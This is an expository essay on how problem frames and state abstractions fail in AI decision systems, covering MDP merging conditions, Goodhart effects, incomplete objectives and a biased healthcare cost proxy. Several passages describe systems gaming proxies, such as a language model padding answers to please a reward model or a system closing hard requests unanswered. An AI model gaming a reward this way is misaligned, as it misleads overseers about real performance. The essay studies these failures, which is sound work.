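# Invalid abstraction and frame instability in AI decision-making

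## What a problem frame is and how it can fail

A problem frame specifies what to keep track of, what to leave out, what causes what, which actions are available, and what the decision is for. It has to be in place before anyone can work out a decision. People set frames all the time, mostly without noticing, and engineers set them for the AI systems that plan stock, route lorries or score patients. A system with a wrong frame may calculate correctly and still act badly, and the calculation may show no sign of the error.

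Take a baker who has to choose how many loaves to bake for tomorrow. A loaf costs her $1 to make and sells for $3, and she throws away what is left at closing time. She looks through her sales book, does some arithmetic and bakes 80. She had settled a good deal before the arithmetic began:

- what she tracks, namely the number of loaves sold each day (the variables);
- what she leaves out or holds fixed, such as the rival shop across the street and her own price (the boundary);
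- what she thinks affects what: custom varies from day to day, and nothing she does in the kitchen changes it (the causal structure);
- what she could do, which is to bake more or fewer loaves, but not to bake a second batch at noon (the available actions);
- what she is after, the highest expected profit for the day (the objective).

Every frame rests on an abstraction, a map from detailed states of the world to fewer, coarser ones that treats some differences as irrelevant. The sales book, for example, reduces a day in the shop to one number. If a map φ treats two detailed states s and s′ as the same, so that φ(s) = φ(s′), anyone who decides from φ alone must do the same thing in both. This is harmless if the same thing is right in both. An abstraction is valid for a decision when it keeps every difference on which that decision depends, and invalid when it merges or omits such a difference.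 This requirement can take several exact forms. Validity depends on the decision as much as on the map, so the sales book can still be a good abstraction for the baker's tax return. Frame instability occurs when a valid frame becomes invalid because the world, the use or the decider's own actions have changed.

### Three mistakes in one bakery

Suppose that half the days are quiet, with 70 customers who want a loaf, and half are busy, with 110. With 80 loaves on the shelf, the baker sells 70 on a quiet day and 80 on a busy one, and the last 30 busy-day customers leave with nothing. The book has no column for those customers, so she takes demand to be 70 or 80 with equal chance. She calculates that 80 loaves should earn her 0.5 × $210 + 0.5 × $240 − $80 = $145 a day, against $140 for 70 loaves and $115 for 110. Her arithmetic is right, but with the actual demand, 110 loaves would earn 0.5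 × $210 + 0.5 × $330 − $110 = $160.

Her frame was wrong from the start, because "80 sold" can describe a day when 80 people wanted bread or a day when 110 did. More records of the same sort will not help her, because as long as she bakes 80, the book will keep filling with 70s and 80s, as she expects. Noting when the shelf emptied would have given her a clue.

Suppose instead that she has a good frame, in which she counts the customers she turns away, but wrongly believes that half the days are busy when only a quarter are. The extra 40 loaves cost $40 and bring in $120 on a busy day, so they are profitable only if more than one day in three is busy. She bakes 110 loaves and earns an average of $130 a day, when baking 70 would have earned her $140. A few weeks of counting will correct this mistake, because she is wrong about the value of something her frame already contains.

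Later, with the right frame and the right numbers, she begins to sell leftovers at half price in the last hour, and regulars learn to come late. The number of people who will pay $3 now depends on how many loaves she has baked, because a full shelf makes it more likely that a cheap loaf will be left at the end of the day. Her assumption that baking does not affect demand was true in spring, but her discount had made it false by autumn. A frame can also fail when its use changes, even if nothing in the shop does. If a food charity borrowed the book to estimate how many households nearby go short of bread, the figures would omit nearly all of those households.

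The essay *When the Map Stops Fitting the Territory* (2026) makes the same distinction between a wrong action in a correct frame and a frame that no longer fits the world. The distinction matters in practice because the usual ways of checking a decision only look for a wrong belief. In *Frame Error*, Linch argues that someone reviewing other people's research can confirm the premises and the logic but still has to ask whether the abstract picture plausibly maps onto the world. People may also have little reason to check whether their frame still fits. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper on AI in business strategy, argues that managers rationally put off renewed learning while their present position is profitable enough.

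### Who sets the frame for an AI system

Operations research applies mathematical optimisation to problems such as stock, routes and rotas. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) describes problem structuring, a line of work in this field in which analysts and the people concerned first discuss what the decisions, objectives and requirements are. Language models now do some of that work. *OptiAgent* (2026), a system in which several language-model agents turn a problem description into a mathematical model, prompts one agent to list five elements: index sets, parameters, decision variables, an objective function and constraints. That agent must not solve anything, but it may send the problem back if the interpretation is too ambiguous.

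The same prompt requires a linear objective and tells the agent to avoid products of decision variables in linear problems. This sensible rule helps keep the model solvable, but it also shapes the frame. Revenue is price times quantity, so if the baker could choose both her price and her output, revenue would be a product of two decision variables. The agent would have to hold the price fixed or work around the product with auxiliary variables. The prompt template may therefore set part of her problem's boundary before the agent receives any details about the bakery.

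*Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) offers a definition that an agent could use to tell whether a request leaves the frame open. Let P be the request, B(P) the set of plausible ways to fill in what it leaves unsaid, and F(P, c) the structure (objective, constraints, decision variables) that results from filling it in with c. The request is "formulation-complete" if and only if F(P, c) = F(P, c′) for every c and c′ in B(P). "How many loaves should I bake to make the most money?" is not formulation-complete because it leaves open whether the bakery can sell yesterday's bread today, so the agent should ask. If it can, each day's baking affects the next day's stock, and the one-day problem becomes a problem over many days.

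The test catches ambiguity but misses an invalid frame when every plausible completion agrees on it. The baker meant to go by her sales book, so an agent that recovered her intention perfectly would use the same book, with the same column missing. *The First Step of Decision Making* has the same limit because its stated aim is to recover the problem the user intended.

An older tradition in software engineering starts from the world outside the machine. It uses the phrase "problem frames", which goes back to the work of Michael Jackson. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) explains the tradition's central idea with an elevator. Sending the control signal only specifies what the machine does, while the requirement is that the elevator arrives safely at the floor. A frame whose variables stop at the signal cannot represent whether the elevator arrived, however well the controller performs by its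 own measure.

Competent people also draw the boundary of the same problem in different places. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares how three research communities would approach self-driving cars. In this comparison, AI safety researchers might model the entire roadway and design incentives for everyone on it. Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy would take the physics and the following distances as given and calculate which dangerous states a car could reach. Researchers in fair machine learning might care more about recording crashes and assigning responsibility for them. The car itself does not determine which of these dynamics are in scope.

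### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The baker does not know whether tomorrow will be busy, which is a matter of chance, or aleatory uncertainty. She may also not know how often busy days come. This is missing information, or epistemic uncertainty, and she can reduce it by counting. She may also doubt whether loaves sold is the right thing to count. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls this doubt about the frame itself ontological uncertainty. The line between chance and missing information depends on the frame. If the baker got hold of the events calendar of the hall next door, she could look up some of what she had put down to chance. Her calculations cannot account for doubt about the frame, because any probability she works out already assumes the frame is right.

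Writers on the subject often trace this last kind of doubt to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot form such a group because the situation is too unusual. Champagne makers face risk in his sense because a steady share of the bottles bursts, so they count the breakage as a fixed cost. A new venture faces uncertainty because it is too unlike other ventures to be grouped with them.

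Knight's uncertainty differs somewhat from doubt about the frame, although the two are often called by the same name. His businessman has a well-formed question, how much the venture will earn, and even answers it with something like odds, but he has no set of past cases to check those odds against. Knight comes closer to doubt about the frame when he mentions in passing "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

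Knight's discussion of grouping has more to do with abstraction. An earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* cites the death rate of American soldiers in the Philippines, which was lower than that of the general population at home. This does not show that the Philippines were healthier, because "general population" lumps together ages and occupations with widely different death rates, and the comparison depends on those differences. Finer sorting is not always the cure, because it leads to a paradox that Knight noticed: men exactly alike in exactly the same circumstances would presumably all die or all survive, leaving no probability to state. A statistical probability therefore always rests on a grouping that ignores something, and the statistics within the group cannot establish whether it ignores the right things.

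Leonard Savage, the founder of Bayesian decision theory, explicitly limited the scope of his theory. His 1954 axioms imply that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways will act as though she had a probability for each state of the world and maximised expected utility. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one there are some bridges you cannot cross before you come to them.

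On Binmore's reading, the limit exists because the decider has to do work that the axioms do not describe before she can apply them. She has to go through every piece of information that might reach her, ask what she would then believe, and revise her gut feelings until all the answers fit together. This is possible for a dice game but not in science, where nobody can guess which possibilities people will take seriously in fifty years. Consistency is also a weak guarantee by itself, since the baker's beliefs about 70s and 80s are consistent.

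Binmore is arguing against the many economists who apply the theory everywhere, and the dispute is unresolved. He does not object to Bayesian statistics where similar starting assumptions have worked well in similar settings. That exception covers a great deal of ordinary practice, but much less of what happens when a system moves to a setting where its frame has no track record.

### Four things that go by similar names

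The "frame problem" of John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) is a puzzle about logic. Suppose a program has two rules: an object has colour c after someone paints it c, and position p after someone moves it to p. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Programmers can add "frame axioms" that list the properties each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so 50 actions and 200 properties would require nearly 10,000.

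Researchers wanted a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. Researchers therefore developed other logics that can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical puzzle as more or less solved. These solutions start from a given list of actions and properties, so they do not help if that list is wrong.

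Daniel Dennett, and later Jerry Fodor, used the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how any thinker knows which of its beliefs to reconsider after it acts. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves the spoon inside the cup. If the robot's job is to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf matters more. This wider question is much closer to the subject of this report, because a frame determines what is relevant. But Dennett and Fodor ask how relevance could be determined at all, whereas a frame is broken when somebody has determined what is relevant to a particular decision and either got it wrong or did not revisit it.

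Fodor defines a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his fridge is on at that time. Switching the fridge off then changes an astronomical number of things, so the rule that most things stay as they are fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the rule needs the right choice of objects and predicates, which logic does not supply.

Framing effects, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, are changes in a choice that come from wording alone. The baker shows one if she bakes less after hearing that she will have leftovers on half her days, but more after hearing that she will sell out on half of them, because both descriptions give her the same information. Language models have a similar weakness. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Reasoning Instability*, the format of a prompt, the order of its contents and even its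 punctuation can shift a model's reasoning. A system could be immune to all of these effects and still have an invalid frame, because rewording a problem can't supply a variable that nobody recorded.

Distribution shift is a change in how often different inputs occur. If a nearby office closes and busy days become rare, the baker faces distribution shift. Her frame still fits, but she needs a new number. The half-price hour was worse because it changed what depends on what. Fauriat's example of a clinical prediction model shows how hard the two kinds of change can be to tell apart. The model gets worse when the severity of disease among its patients shifts, "whether because the catchment area has changed, or because diagnostic practice has changed". A new catchment area may only bring a different mix of the same kinds of patient, but a new diagnostic practice can change which patients a recorded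 diagnosis covers, so the variable no longer means what it did. The two kinds of change also overlap, because a frame that merges two kinds of case relies on their average, and a shift in the mix can make that average wrong.

Some chatbot developers use nearly the same terms for a different problem. *Frame Stability*, a thread on the AI company Hugging Face's forum, defines a frame as a "reasoning stance" made up of a role, a point of view, assumptions and a level of abstraction. It uses "frame failures" for cases where a model drops that stance under pressure from a user. There, the problem is mostly that the frame changes when it should hold. Frame instability as defined above is nearly the reverse, since the frame typically stays the same while the situation changes.

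### Where frames break

Neither "invalid abstraction" nor "frame instability" is a settled term. Writers on related problems use other terms, such as "frame error" (Linch) and "abstraction drift" (*Holding the Invariants*).

A frame can fail in its objective, when the quantity it maximises no longer represents what people wanted from it. The baker who tries to get the most out of every day may drive away regulars she would rather have kept. A frame can also fail at its boundary, when something it leaves out or holds fixed begins to matter. The rival shop would begin to matter if it closed and its customers crossed the street. Finally, a frame can fail in its causal grain, when it describes causes too coarsely or too finely for the decision. "Rain" is too coarse if it covers both the drizzle that drives passers-by into the shop and the downpour that keeps them at home.

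## When leaving out detail is safe, and how it stops being safe

The baker lost money because her sales book merged days that needed different amounts of baking. The book also left out what her customers wore, but that omission did no harm. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers in this field have worked out conditions that distinguish harmful omissions from harmless ones in the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions.

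Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, use a Markov decision process (MDP) about a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive her to one of four stops. A state describes the whole situation at one moment by specifying which of 25 squares the taxi is on, where the passenger is (at one of the four stops or in the taxi), and which stop she wants to go to. That makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The taxi can drive north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put her down. For each state s and action a, the MDP gives a reward R(s, a) and, for every state s′, the probability T(s, a, s′) that the taxi will be in s′ next. Most actions have a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger has a reward of 20. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so with γ = 0.95 a reward one step away is worth 95% of the same reward now. "Markov"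 means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the taxi got there.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of an action, Q*(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, so the best actions in s are those with the highest Q*(s, a). Finding these values takes longer as the number of states grows, and every extra variable multiplies that number. Engineers therefore want to merge states where it is safe.

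### Conditions for merging two states

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, reviewed earlier methods of merging and defined five conditions. The strictest preserves the rewards and transitions themselves. A map φ may put states s₁ and s₂ in the same group only if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ T(s₂, a, s′),

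where each sum runs over all the states s′ in G. The two states may lead to different detailed states, as long as they lead to each group with the same probability. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, gives the condition in this form and also uses its other name, bisimulation. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a revision of a 2016 conference paper, have an example that meets it. On a grid ten squares high and four wide, an agent earns reward only at the top. Every square in a row is equally far from the top, so the agent can forget its column and plan with ten states instead of 40.

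The other conditions allow more merging. One requires equal action values under every policy, including bad ones. A more permissive one requires only that each action have the same Q* in both states, even if the action leads to different next states. The next ignores inferior actions and requires only that the states share a best action with the same value. The weakest requires only a shared best action. In the taxi problem, the taxi has to reach a waiting passenger before her destination affects what it should do. Two states that differ only in her destination therefore share a best action while she waits, but that action has a lower value in the state with the longer ride, so only the weakest condition allows the taxi to merge them.

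*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) compares how much some of these conditions reduce the number of states. In its example, a state contains a position, a colour and a counter, and the last two can each take d values. An agent that has to preserve Q* for every action can drop the counter but must keep the colour, because the colour determines the penalty for the action that changes it. The number of states then grows with d instead of d². An agent that only has to preserve the best action and its value can also drop the colour, so the number of states no longer depends on d. Under the weakest condition, the agent can also drop one of the two position coordinates, but planning in the merged problem then produces a suboptimal policy for the original problem.

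This can happen only under the weakest condition. Under the other four, the best policy for the merged problem is also best for the original. Researchers are still looking for good ways to secure this property, which *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes as a fundamental challenge. (Causal models have comparable conditions, which concern the effects of interventions.)

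### How a harmless omission can mislead a learner

The failure of the weakest condition is surprising because the merged states share a best action, so the agent can still express a best policy without telling them apart. Jong and Stone illustrate the failure with an example that has four states and two actions. It can be retold with the baker, who takes a stall at a Saturday market. If she drives straight there, she gets a good pitch and takes $300, whether or not she calls out to passers-by. If she stops on the way to make a delivery worth $100, she arrives late and gets a bad pitch, where she takes $100 if she calls out and nothing if she stays quiet. Calling out is a best action on either pitch, so once she is at the market she can ignore which pitch she has. Her best plan is to drive straight there and call out, which earns $300, compared with $200 if she makes the delivery first and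 then calls out.

Suppose a learning system merges the two pitches into a single state, "at the market", with some value V. Ignoring discounting, it values driving straight there at V and making the delivery at $100 + V. The delivery therefore looks $100 better whatever V is, when it is actually $100 worse. The pitch affects what she should do on the way, even though it makes no difference to her choices once she is at the market.

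Following this policy will not reveal the mistake either. If the system always recommends the delivery, the baker always gets the bad pitch, so the system learns that V is $100. It then predicts that she will take $200 each Saturday, and she does.

The learner in the story could be using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's value. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning can settle on an inferior policy under the weakest condition. If the merged states also have the same value for their best action, the estimates still indicate a best policy, but they may never settle unless the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns. Under the three stricter conditions, Q-learning settles on a best policy.

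The baker needs the pitch only to predict what she will earn. Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2008), in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, make the general point that accurate coarse predictions usually require some distinctions finer than those the agent cares about. An engineer who keeps only the variables that appear in the final choice may therefore drop one that the forecasts depend on.

Testing variables one at a time can also mislead. Jong and Stone point out that if a state contains two copies of a relevant variable, an agent can ignore either copy but not both. For example, the baker's till and her count of leftover loaves might each reveal how many loaves she sold. Someone who removes each in turn from a forecasting system and sees no harm still has no grounds for removing both.

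To fix this, Jong and Stone keep the full states for the agent's main decisions and confine each merge to an optional routine. The agent ignores the supposedly irrelevant variable only while it runs that routine, and it can learn not to start the routine in states where ignoring the variable is unsafe. This keeps some of the benefit of merging states without making every decision depend on the merge.

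### What a near match can cost

States rarely match exactly. In one of the test problems used by Abel and colleagues, which had 100 states and randomly chosen transitions, no two states had the same optimal action values, so exact merging saved nothing. They therefore allowed states to merge if their Q* values differed by at most ε for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the merged problem's best policy in the original problem loses at most

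2ε / (1 − γ)²

in total discounted reward, wherever it starts.

The proof builds up this error in stages. Merging changes the estimated value of an action by at most ε / (1 − γ). An agent choosing between two actions can lose up to twice that much value, because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

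The guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, and at that value no policy can earn more than 1 / (1 − γ) = 20. The bound on the loss is 0.8 when ε is 0.001 and 8 when ε is 0.01. When ε is 0.025, the bound is 20, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 20 anyway.

Another of their bounds covers states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other. For a problem with |S| states, it is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³. This is much larger because small differences in transitions can add up over many states and steps. With 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.000013. However, an engineer can compare rewards and transitions without solving the problem first, while comparing Q* values requires the solution that merging was supposed to make easier to find. Abel and colleagues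 did solve each test problem before merging its states, which was reasonable for an experiment but would save no work in practice.

In experiments by Abel and colleagues, the actual loss depended a good deal on the problem. In the random problem, performance declined gradually as ε rose, because many policies were almost as good as the best one. In a small taxi problem, the merged policy lost nothing until ε reached about 0.025, and then its performance fell sharply. They attribute the sharp drop to the goal: the taxi earns nothing unless it completes the job, so it loses all its reward once merging hides a fact it needs to do so.

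### When the hidden mix changes

A merged state also needs a reward. Abel and colleagues define it as a weighted average over the states in the group, R(G, a) = Σ ω(s)R(s, a), where the weights ω(s) add up to 1. They average the transition probabilities in the same way. Their loss bounds hold for any weights because an average of nearly equal numbers is close to each of them. If the numbers are far apart, the average depends on the weights, and a system that learns from data gets its weights from how often each state happened to occur.

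For example, a system that handles customers' requests might either act on a request itself or decline and pass it to a member of staff. Acting gains 10 points on an easy request and loses 20 on a hard one, while declining scores 0. The system has no variable for difficulty, so it treats easy and hard requests alike. If 90% of requests are easy, acting gains an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points per request. If only 60% are easy, the average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If a share p of requests is easy, the average is 30p − 20, so acting breaks even when two thirds of requests are easy.

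| Share of easy requests | Points per request if the system acts on all of them | Points per request if it acts only on easy ones | Cost of acting on the hard ones too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 2 |
| 80% | +4 | +8 | 4 |
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 8 |

The value of an easy request doesn't change from row to row, and neither does the value of a hard one. Only the mix of easy and hard requests changes, and the system has no record of it. The mix could change with a new group of customers or with the season, for example if people who rarely need help all write in at the end of the tax year.

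The system's own policy can also change the mix of requests. Suppose that 90 easy and 10 hard requests arrive each day, and that the system mishandles every hard request, so each one comes back the next day. On the first day the system earns 900 − 200 = 700 points. By the fifth day it faces 50 hard requests and 90 easy ones, so only 64% are easy, and it loses 100 points. The market stall had a similar problem, since the choice of route determined which pitch "at the market" referred to. A traffic forecast can likewise fill a quiet road by sending too many drivers down it.

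If the system keeps updating its average, it will eventually estimate that acting earns less than declining, and it will start to decline every request. At a 60% share, it will then earn 0 points per request, while a system that could recognise the hard requests would earn 6. The new data correct the average, but the states stay merged. A merge that meets the strictest condition avoids this problem because the numbers being averaged are equal, so changing their weights doesn't change the average. It can still fail if the rewards or transitions change in some of the merged states but not others.

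A merge can also fail when engineers reuse it on a new task. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps every variable that mattered in at least one of a sample of problems, then uses only those variables in new problems of the same family. They note that these variables may not be enough if the sample is small or the new problem is rare. For example, if the sampled shops receive only easy requests, a variable for difficulty might never matter, and the algorithm would then drop it.

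### Merging predictions that lead to the same policy

Tanwisuth (2025) applies a similar idea to an agent's internal predictions in *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities*. The paper is an unpublished draft that Tanwisuth describes as work in progress. The agent has several internal "experts", each of which gives every action a score between 0 and 1. It averages the experts' scores for each action and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(score(a)/τ), where score(a) is the average. When τ, called the temperature, is low, the agent nearly always picks the action with the highest score, and when τ is high, it spreads its choices more evenly.

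Tanwisuth's criterion merges two sets of expert scores if and only if they lead to exactly the same policy at the current temperature. This is the coarsest merge that never changes the agent's behaviour. Since exact equality may be too hard to check, the draft also has a version that lets the policies within a group differ by a small tolerance. Another test checks that the policy would stay nearly the same if the agent trusted some experts more than others. If either test fails, the agent abstains.

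The criterion makes validity depend on what the agent will do, much as the weakest condition for merging states does. It avoids the market-stall problem because the agent makes only one decision, so no earlier choice can depend on details hidden by the merge. Tanwisuth says it would be natural to extend the criterion to several steps, but the same problem could then return.

More seriously, the tests compare the experts' predictions only with one another. If all the experts had learned from a period when 90% of requests were easy, they would agree that the system should act, and they would still agree after the share fell to 60%. The draft's worked example also miscalculates the leading action's probability as about 0.88, when the formula gives 0.99. With the correct figures, both differences that it presents as failures are well below its threshold of 0.01, so the agent would pass.

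### If every abstraction leaks

Programmers say that an abstraction "leaks" when the details it hides affect the result anyway. It is plausible that all useful abstractions leak, and someone might object that validity is therefore an ideal with no practical use. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls the exact abstractions of mathematics and computer science "an unusual corner case". Even a logic gate on a computer chip, which treats 0.01 and 0.02 volts as the same zero, occasionally gives the wrong output because of noise.

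A leaky abstraction can be the better choice when data are limited. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) studies how to choose between abstractions in that situation. A coarse abstraction introduces error by merging states that differ, but a fine one requires estimating more quantities from the same data. If a company has records of only 20 requests, two of them hard, a system that separates hard requests from easy ones has to estimate the cost of the hard ones from two examples.

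An abstraction can leak and still be valid, because validity depends on the decision being made and how much error is acceptable. The essay gives the example of a street map of New York that leaves out potholes and street widths. The map is still reliable for many questions about distance, but a driver with an unusually wide lorry needs one that shows street widths.

Suppose the company will accept losing up to 3 points per request compared with a system that can recognise hard requests. Acting on everything loses 20 points for every hard request, so the merge is valid for this purpose as long as at least 85% of requests are easy. At 80%, the system still earns 4 points per request, so a manager who looked only at the earnings might see nothing wrong. But the merge is already invalid by the company's standard, because the system earns 4 points less per request than one that can recognise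 hard requests.

The objection still has some force, because a company can't check validity without knowing something about the details it left out. It has to know what a hard request costs to work out the 85% limit, and it has to count hard requests to find out whether it is still above that limit. It could have someone read a sample, which would be much cheaper than labelling every request. But sampling is less reassuring in a problem like the small taxi one, where performance held steady until the merge hid something essential and then fell abruptly.

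## Objectives that stop standing for what was wanted

When hard requests became common, the system that handled customers' requests lost points, so anyone watching the score would eventually have noticed. An objective failure, by contrast, can look like success, because the score goes up as the system correctly maximises a target that no longer tracks what people wanted. If the company had given a point for every request closed within a minute, the system could have raised its score by closing hard requests unanswered.

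The company used speed because its records have no column for "helped the customer". Speed was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A proxy is also an abstraction, because it treats two outcomes as equally good whenever they have the same score. Treating them as equal may do little harm while people only use the proxy to describe what happens. But a system that optimises the proxy will seek high scores wherever they are easiest to get, including cases where a high score doesn't reflect what people want.

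### Four ways a proxy comes apart

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four:

- Regressional: choosing a high score also chooses a large error. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets some tall people who play badly.
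- Extremal: the relationship fails at extreme values. An instrument that reads too low in very strong winds is a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal: acting on the proxy, or on something connected with it, changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills on a windy site may slow the wind there.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

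The regressional effect is unavoidable but often mild. Suppose a score M is the true value G plus a random error, and that G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. The expected value of G is then M/2, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the correction halves every estimate without changing the ranking, so the top scorer is still the best choice.

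However, the size of the effect depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If huge errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score goes with a *lower* true value among the top scorers, so optimizing the score further does harm. The paper suggests that this strong effect may apply to essentially any algorithm that modifies the complex environment it works in.

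Language models offer an example of the causal effect. Developers often train a "reward model" on people's judgments of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which long answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. The reward model may then learn to favour length, and the language model can raise its score by writing more without adding information.

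### What happens to the things a target omits

A target can cause harm through what it omits, even if it perfectly measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a target that includes only some of them.

The model assumes the person's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0 the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's target rises with each attribute it includes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the target, which either reaches its maximum or rises without end.

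Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can total at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the target, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible run, with a starting point chosen to keep the numbers simple.

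| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The target rises at every stage, while overall utility rises and then falls. In the last step, the system gives up two units of diversity and well-being for 0.14 units of revenue and engagement, because the target leaves out diversity and well-being.

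The same swap shows that if the robot settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose one were above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint, which the robot could use to raise an attribute in its target. The target could then go higher, so the robot would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem concerns the case where the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u. Loosely, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. If and only if this condition holds, every incomplete target leads utility to fall to any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition, because each extra unit of revenue then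 matters less while each lost unit of well-being matters more.

The shared constraint causes the omitted attributes to be drained, and the low floor on those attributes determines how bad the result gets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the constraint's importance by removing the trade-off it creates. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, and its target values the others as the person does, every gain in the target is an equal gain in utility, so the omission does no harm relative to the starting point. The floor in their example is fairly mild. Because amounts are squared, a negative amount of diversity uses up space just as a positive amount does, so the system gains nothing by going below zero, and the loss in the table stops at 14.14. Whether real losses would be larger depends on how bad things are when an omitted attribute reaches its minimum, which the theorem does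 not determine.

The target in the table was a good choice at the start. Revenue and engagement were scarce, so a little of the limited space did about seven times as much good there as it did for diversity or well-being. At the best point, all four uses of the space were equally valuable, and after that the target directed space to the wrong uses. The system's own success caused this frame instability, as nobody had changed the target.

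Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore let the person replace the target at regular intervals with one that covers whatever currently matters most. They prove that this improves matters as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The person must also know what matters most at each moment, which is a lot to assume. (In this model the robot may be able to predict every attribute perfectly and merely lack a reason to protect some. Leaving a variable out of the world model is a failure of the boundary.)

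### When cost stood in for need

In the 2010s, large American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex health needs. It used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. Cost was a plausible proxy for health need, since sicker people generally need and receive more care.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. They used medical records to compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, where the programme picked patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Yet the two groups had roughly the same costs at each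 score, so checking the cost predictions would have revealed little wrong.

Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. The score therefore did not distinguish patients who needed little care from those who needed more and did not get it, and predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected this.

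Black patients made up 17.7% of those the original algorithm picked automatically. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity. People easily confuse it with the increase that a corrected target would produce, but the simulation doesn't show that, because it used recorded illnesses that a new algorithm would have to predict.

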